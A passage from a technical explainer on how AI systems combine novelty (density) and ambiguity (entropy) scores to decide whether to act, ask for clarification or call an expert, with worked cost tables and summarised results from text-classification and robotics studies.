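| Novel | 60 | 10 | 68 |

On clear inputs, the system and the expert are both right 99% of the time. On the ambiguous input, both have to guess between two equally likely answers, so asking the expert adds 5 to the cost without improving accuracy. Asking for clarification costs 8 and reduces the error rate to 2%. On the novel input, the system is right 40% of the time and the expert 95%, and clarification doesn't help.

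The system reports 99% confidence on the novel input. Using its own probabilities, it would calculate an expected loss of 1 from acting, the same as for a clear input, but the actual expected loss is 60.

Now suppose that 1,000 inputs include 900 clear, 80 ambiguous and 20 novel ones. The total cost depends on the rule:

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always act | 6,100 |
| Ask for clarification when entropy is high, otherwise act | 2,900 |
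| Flag ambiguous and novel inputs alike, and send all of them to an expert | 5,500 |
| Flag ambiguous and novel inputs alike, and ask for clarification on all of them | 3,060 |
| Send novel inputs to an expert and ask for clarification on ambiguous ones | 1,900 |

The third and fourth rules flag every problem input but can't distinguish novel inputs from ambiguous ones. Both cost more than the second rule, which misses every novel input.

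The last rule assumes perfect scores. If the density score detects every novel input but also flags 1% of familiar ones, the total rises only to about 1,980. If it detects half the novel inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones, as a detector with an AUROC in the mid-80s might, the total is about 2,800, which is barely better than using entropy alone.

Much of the benefit also depends on the first helper being unable to redirect the case. Suppose an expert who receives an ambiguous numeral recognises that it fits two digits and asks the sender which was meant. The case then costs 15 instead of 55, with 5 for the expert and 10 for the clarification. Sending every flagged input to such an expert would cost 2,300, only 400 more than the perfect two-score rule. Separate scores are therefore most valuable when help is slow or hard to redirect.

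### Ways to combine the scores

DDU's own rule checks density first and entropy second. An AI system could apply it by sending low-density inputs to an expert, asking for clarification when density and entropy are both high, and acting on the rest. It would never have to compare a log-density with an entropy. The drawback is that the density cut-off is sharp, so an input just below it goes to an expert even if the network's prediction is confident and correct.

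A sum of the two scores has no such boundary, but entropy barely affects a plain sum. With ten digits, entropy is at most 3.32 bits, while the log-densities of familiar pictures can differ by hundreds. Suppose a clear 4 has a log-density of 1,100 and an entropy of 0.05, while the half-closed numeral has a log-density of 1,200 and an entropy of 1. Subtracting the log-density from the entropy gives −1,099.95 for the clear 4 and −1,199 for the numeral, so the clear 4 counts as much more uncertain.

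Multiplying the entropy by 200 would correct the order in this case, but a suitable weight depends on the network. Log-density also has no lower limit, so a few extreme values can still outweigh everything else.

Vazhentsev and colleagues used ranks in their text classification rule for this reason. A rank is an input's position when a set of inputs is sorted by a score. For inputs with low density, their combined score is

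(1 − α) R(novelty) + α R(ambiguity)

where R is the rank and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Ranks put both scores on the same scale and limit the influence of extreme values.

Averaging ranks can still hide a confident mistake. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases ranked from lowest to highest, the shoe ranks 1,000th for novelty but only 100th for ambiguity. With α at 0.5, its combined score is 550. A half-closed numeral that ranks 980th for ambiguity has a high density, so the rule uses only its ambiguity rank and gives it a score of 980. If people can review only the top 10% of cases, they will see the numeral and miss the shoe. Using the higher of the two ranks would give the shoe a score of 1,000.

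Combining the two scores into a single number, however well scaled, also loses the information about which kind of help to seek. This didn't matter for Vazhentsev and colleagues, whose system could only act or refer the case to a human reviewer.

Engineers could instead train a small model to predict from both scores how bad the outcome of each option would be. They would need novel examples with known outcomes, and a rule learned from shoes might not work for coffee stains.

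### Setting the cut-offs

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a cut-off with a known error rate. Suppose an engineer has the log-densities of 1,000 familiar pictures held out of training. A new familiar picture is equally likely to fall anywhere in their order, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 held-out pictures, no cut-off set this way can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the chance that a new familiar picture falls below even the lowest one is more than 1%.

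As with DDU's own 1% rule, this limits false alarms on familiar inputs but doesn't show how many novel inputs the system will detect.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most queries can be needless. If one picture in a thousand is novel, the system flags about ten familiar pictures for each novel one. Under the penalties above, each needless query about a clear picture adds 5 and each detected novel picture saves 50, so the density check only breaks even. With 20 novel pictures per thousand, the check is clearly worthwhile.

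False alarms also accumulate when a system checks its inputs repeatedly. A robot that makes 100 independent checks during a task, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of successful attempts. The engineer should therefore calibrate the cut-off on whole attempts rather than single checks.

The costs suggest a cut-off for the ambiguity score. Clarification costs 10 in total, so it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. With two classes, a 10% chance of error corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits, but if the same 10% is spread evenly over nine digits, the entropy is 0.79 bits. The top probability is therefore a better guide than entropy for this decision. A cut-off on either works only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the input has passed the density check.

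Some evaluations implicitly set a penalty for asking questions. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. Under this formula, one more question improves the score only if it raises the chance of a correct step by more than the current score. A system that scores 0.8 would lower its score by asking about the half-closed numeral, even though the answer raises its chance of being right from 50% to 98%. Under the penalties in the example, a question is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 8 points.

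### Tests on text

The rank-based rule of Vazhentsev and colleagues usually beat both of the scores it combines, but it helped least when the test data differed from the training data. They measured this difference by training a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their features. The classifier couldn't tell them apart for ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements, and the combined rule improved on the better single score by 11%. For Amazon reviews, the classifier usually could, and the improvement was 0.3%.

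In their experiments with the ELECTRA language model, density alone did worse than the softmax score on all four of the most shifted datasets. On the Amazon reviews, its area under the error curve was 4,711, compared with 3,529 for the softmax (lower is better). These results contradict their suggestion that most mistakes on shifted data come from novel inputs, which the density score already handles well. A more likely explanation is that they chose the weight and cut-offs on held-out training texts, which don't show how useful density will be after a shift.

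The cost was small. The rule added less than 5% to the time needed to classify a text, compared with 400% for an ensemble.

Models that write text have no fixed classes, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) fits one Gaussian to the averaged features of the training inputs and another to those of the reference outputs. It replaces softmax entropy with perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own output a low probability. It also tests a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to general text.

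The table gives the AUROC in percent for detecting novel text with a model trained to summarise BBC articles. The distances are for the features of the summaries.

| Novel text | Perplexity | Gaussian distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1 | 98.5 | 99.8 |

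The model usually gave summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles a lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. A system that asked for help when perplexity was high would therefore have asked more often about the familiar BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles was a summary containing only a copyright notice.

Ren and colleagues report that perplexity is a reasonable guide to quality on familiar text, and that combining it with a distance score works much better on shifted text. Their result supports using both kinds of score, although they fitted their Gaussians without classes or spectral normalisation.

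They also trained a classifier to separate the training text from general text. Using the features of the input articles, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 99.7, compared with 82.8 for the relative distance. But the classifier gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to casual dialogues. The relative distance placed the news between the training text and the dialogues, which is more useful for deciding which articles the model can still summarise.

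None of the scores worked on legal text in a translation test, where AUROCs ranged from 36 to 51. The legal text shared many words with the training data. A system using these scores would translate it without asking for help, which is harmless only if the translations are good.

Some language models already ask for clarification without an explicit rule. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three GPT models on placing pieces according to another person's instructions. With text input, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 23.8% of turns, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-4.1. All three held off acting more often when the entropy of their stated beliefs was higher. But the fifteenfold difference between models on the same task suggests that a model's general tendency to ask matters as much as its uncertainty. An explicit cut-off would let engineers set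 the rate of questions according to how harmful mistakes and unnecessary questions would be.

### Tests on robots

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot system that chooses between the same three options as in the cost example. It samples ten possible action sequences, predicts their outcomes, and describes each outcome in words. A vision-language model then estimates which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of plausible choices:

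- If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several choices, the robot asks the user a question.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control.

An instruction to move a cup to a bin is ambiguous when one bin is for clean cups and the other for dirty ones. Yuan and colleagues set the cut-off using 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and aimed for the set to include the right choices 85% of the time. They calibrated on whole tasks, so the 85% target applies even though each decision affects the next.

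Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15%. The system also needed less human control than two alternatives. The table shows the average share of steps that needed a person, counting each question as one step.

| Task | Three-way rule | Person decides when to step in | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
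| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Ensemble disagreement probably caused so many interventions because tasks often have several good solutions. The networks can then disagree about which movement to make even when each would succeed. The comparison also depends on questions carrying a low penalty, whereas in the cost example asking a question carries a higher penalty than calling an expert.

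The system's "none of the above" choice comes from the same model that evaluates the other choices, so it could fail when the model is confidently wrong about a scene. The system doesn't use a density score, which could provide a separate check.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian feature score to detect failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. For each position in a sequence of planned actions, the method fits one Gaussian to the last-layer features and measures the Mahalanobis distance from it. A second score measures whether successive plans agree. The system raises an alarm if either score crosses its cut-off, and setting the cut-offs requires no examples of failure.

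They tested two models on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per model and task. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failure scores higher than every success.

| Task and model | Feature distance | Plan consistency | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
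| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On this measure, plan consistency alone was better on average than the combination, because a rule that triggers on either score also includes the weaker score's false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues still conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. But the feature distance tends to detect failures earlier, when a person still has time to step in. The two scores together added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

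Both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, since its features and plans may look normal.

### When is a novel input worth referring?

The expected benefit of asking an expert depends on how much better the expert would do than the system, which novelty alone doesn't measure. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* by letting a robot policy, the network that chooses a robot's actions, refer situations to a stronger policy.

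Their novelty score is the variance of a Gaussian process fitted to the policy's features, not a Gaussian density. This variance is close to 0 next to a training observation and close to 1 far from all of them. They leave a comparison with density scores to future work. Like DDU, the method uses a single network, but it doesn't constrain the features.

On ten simulated household tasks, Keller and colleagues rated the order of referrals for help on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible order in hindsight. Two versions of their score reached 0.50 and 0.51, and disagreement between two policies reached 0.48, but counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.52. The scores mostly distinguished tasks the policy had never trained on from those it had. Within a task, after some further training, the best-performing score reached only 0.11.

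Referral within tasks worked better when Keller and colleagues altered the inputs in ways that only the stronger policy had trained on. The better version of their score then reached 0.46. The benefit varied greatly with the alteration:

| Alteration | Weaker policy succeeds | Stronger policy succeeds | Saving from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% | −5 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% | 45 |
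| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% | 40 |
| Objects given other names | 27% | 68% | 36 |

The last column uses the penalties from the earlier example, 100 for a failure and 5 for a referral. Referral reduces the expected penalty only if the stronger policy's success rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. When something hid most of the target object, the stronger policy's success rate was 9 points lower, so referral would raise the expected penalty by 14 (9 from added failures and 5 for the referral). A system can learn such differences only by recording what happens after it asks for help.

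These robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error.

### What the known failures would cost

DDU's failures on images could make a system act when it should ask for help, ask for the wrong kind of help, or ask when it should act. The table uses the density-first rule and the costs from the earlier example.

| Failure | What the system does | Cost | Cost of the best option |
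|---|---|---|---|
| A novel input has the features of a familiar class | acts | 60 | 10 |
| The network memorised conflicting labels and gives an ambiguous input low entropy | acts | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong labels widened the Gaussians, and a novel input falls between two classes | asks for clarification | 68 | 10 |
| An ambiguous input falls between two tight, distant classes | asks an expert | 55 | 10 |
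| A clear input has a low density because its class had too few training pictures | asks an expert | 6 | 1 |
| Random label errors raised the entropy of a clear input | asks for clarification | at least 8 | 1 |

Each needless query adds little cost, but clear inputs are common. If a badly fitted density score led the system to send all 900 clear inputs to an expert, the extra cost would be 4,500, more than the cost of acting on all the ambiguous ones.

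Under shift, a score that ranks errors poorly can still lead to good decisions about when to ask for help. In the fog example, the density check rejects every foggy photograph, including the 70% that the network labels correctly. Acting on a foggy photograph has an average loss of 30, compared with 10 for asking an expert, so the system should ask about all of them. If the network were still right 95% of the time, acting would have an average loss of only 5 and would be the better choice. To decide, the system needs an estimate of its accuracy in fog, which it could get by asking about a small sample first.

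### Learning from the answers

An expert's label can also become training data, so the system should need to ask about similar inputs less often. How quickly this happens depends on the novelty score. Suppose a digit reader has 1,000 training pictures of 7s, and a 7 with a bar through it is eight standard deviations from their mean in one direction, which lowers its log-density by 32. If an engineer adds one labelled example and refits the Gaussian without retraining the network, the log-density is still lowered by about 30. After ten examples, it is still lowered by about 20, so the system would keep asking about a kind of 7 that an expert has already labelled many times.

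Adding about a hundred examples of the barred 7 would make it look familiar but would also widen the Gaussian. An unrelated input halfway between the ordinary and barred 7s would then look familiar too, although no training picture resembles it. Retraining the network could avoid this by moving the barred 7s closer to the ordinary ones.

The Gaussian process variance used by Keller and colleagues responds much faster. With one of their settings, it falls to about 0.001 at an observation as soon as that observation is added to the training set. They used the score to choose 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds of training, with no repeats. The 75 requests included an average of 69 and 63 different demonstrations with two ensemble scores, and 46 with random choice. The policy's final success rate was 66% with one version of their score, 62% and 64% with the ensemble scores, and 55% with random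 choice. Some of the advantage over random choice may come from avoiding repeats.

Clarifications are less useful as training data. Learning that one half-closed numeral was a 4 doesn't determine what the next one is, so the rate of these questions should stay roughly constant unless the system receives more information with each picture.

Engineers also have to reset the cut-offs after retraining, because both scores change with the network. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their robot system for this reason whenever they train it on human corrections.

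A system that learns only from its own queries can't discover its confident mistakes. If a shoe has the features of a 4, the system acts without asking, so no one supplies a label and retraining doesn't correct the error. Sending a small random sample of accepted inputs to an expert would expose some of these mistakes. At the costs above, checking 1% of 1,000 inputs would add about 50 to the total cost.
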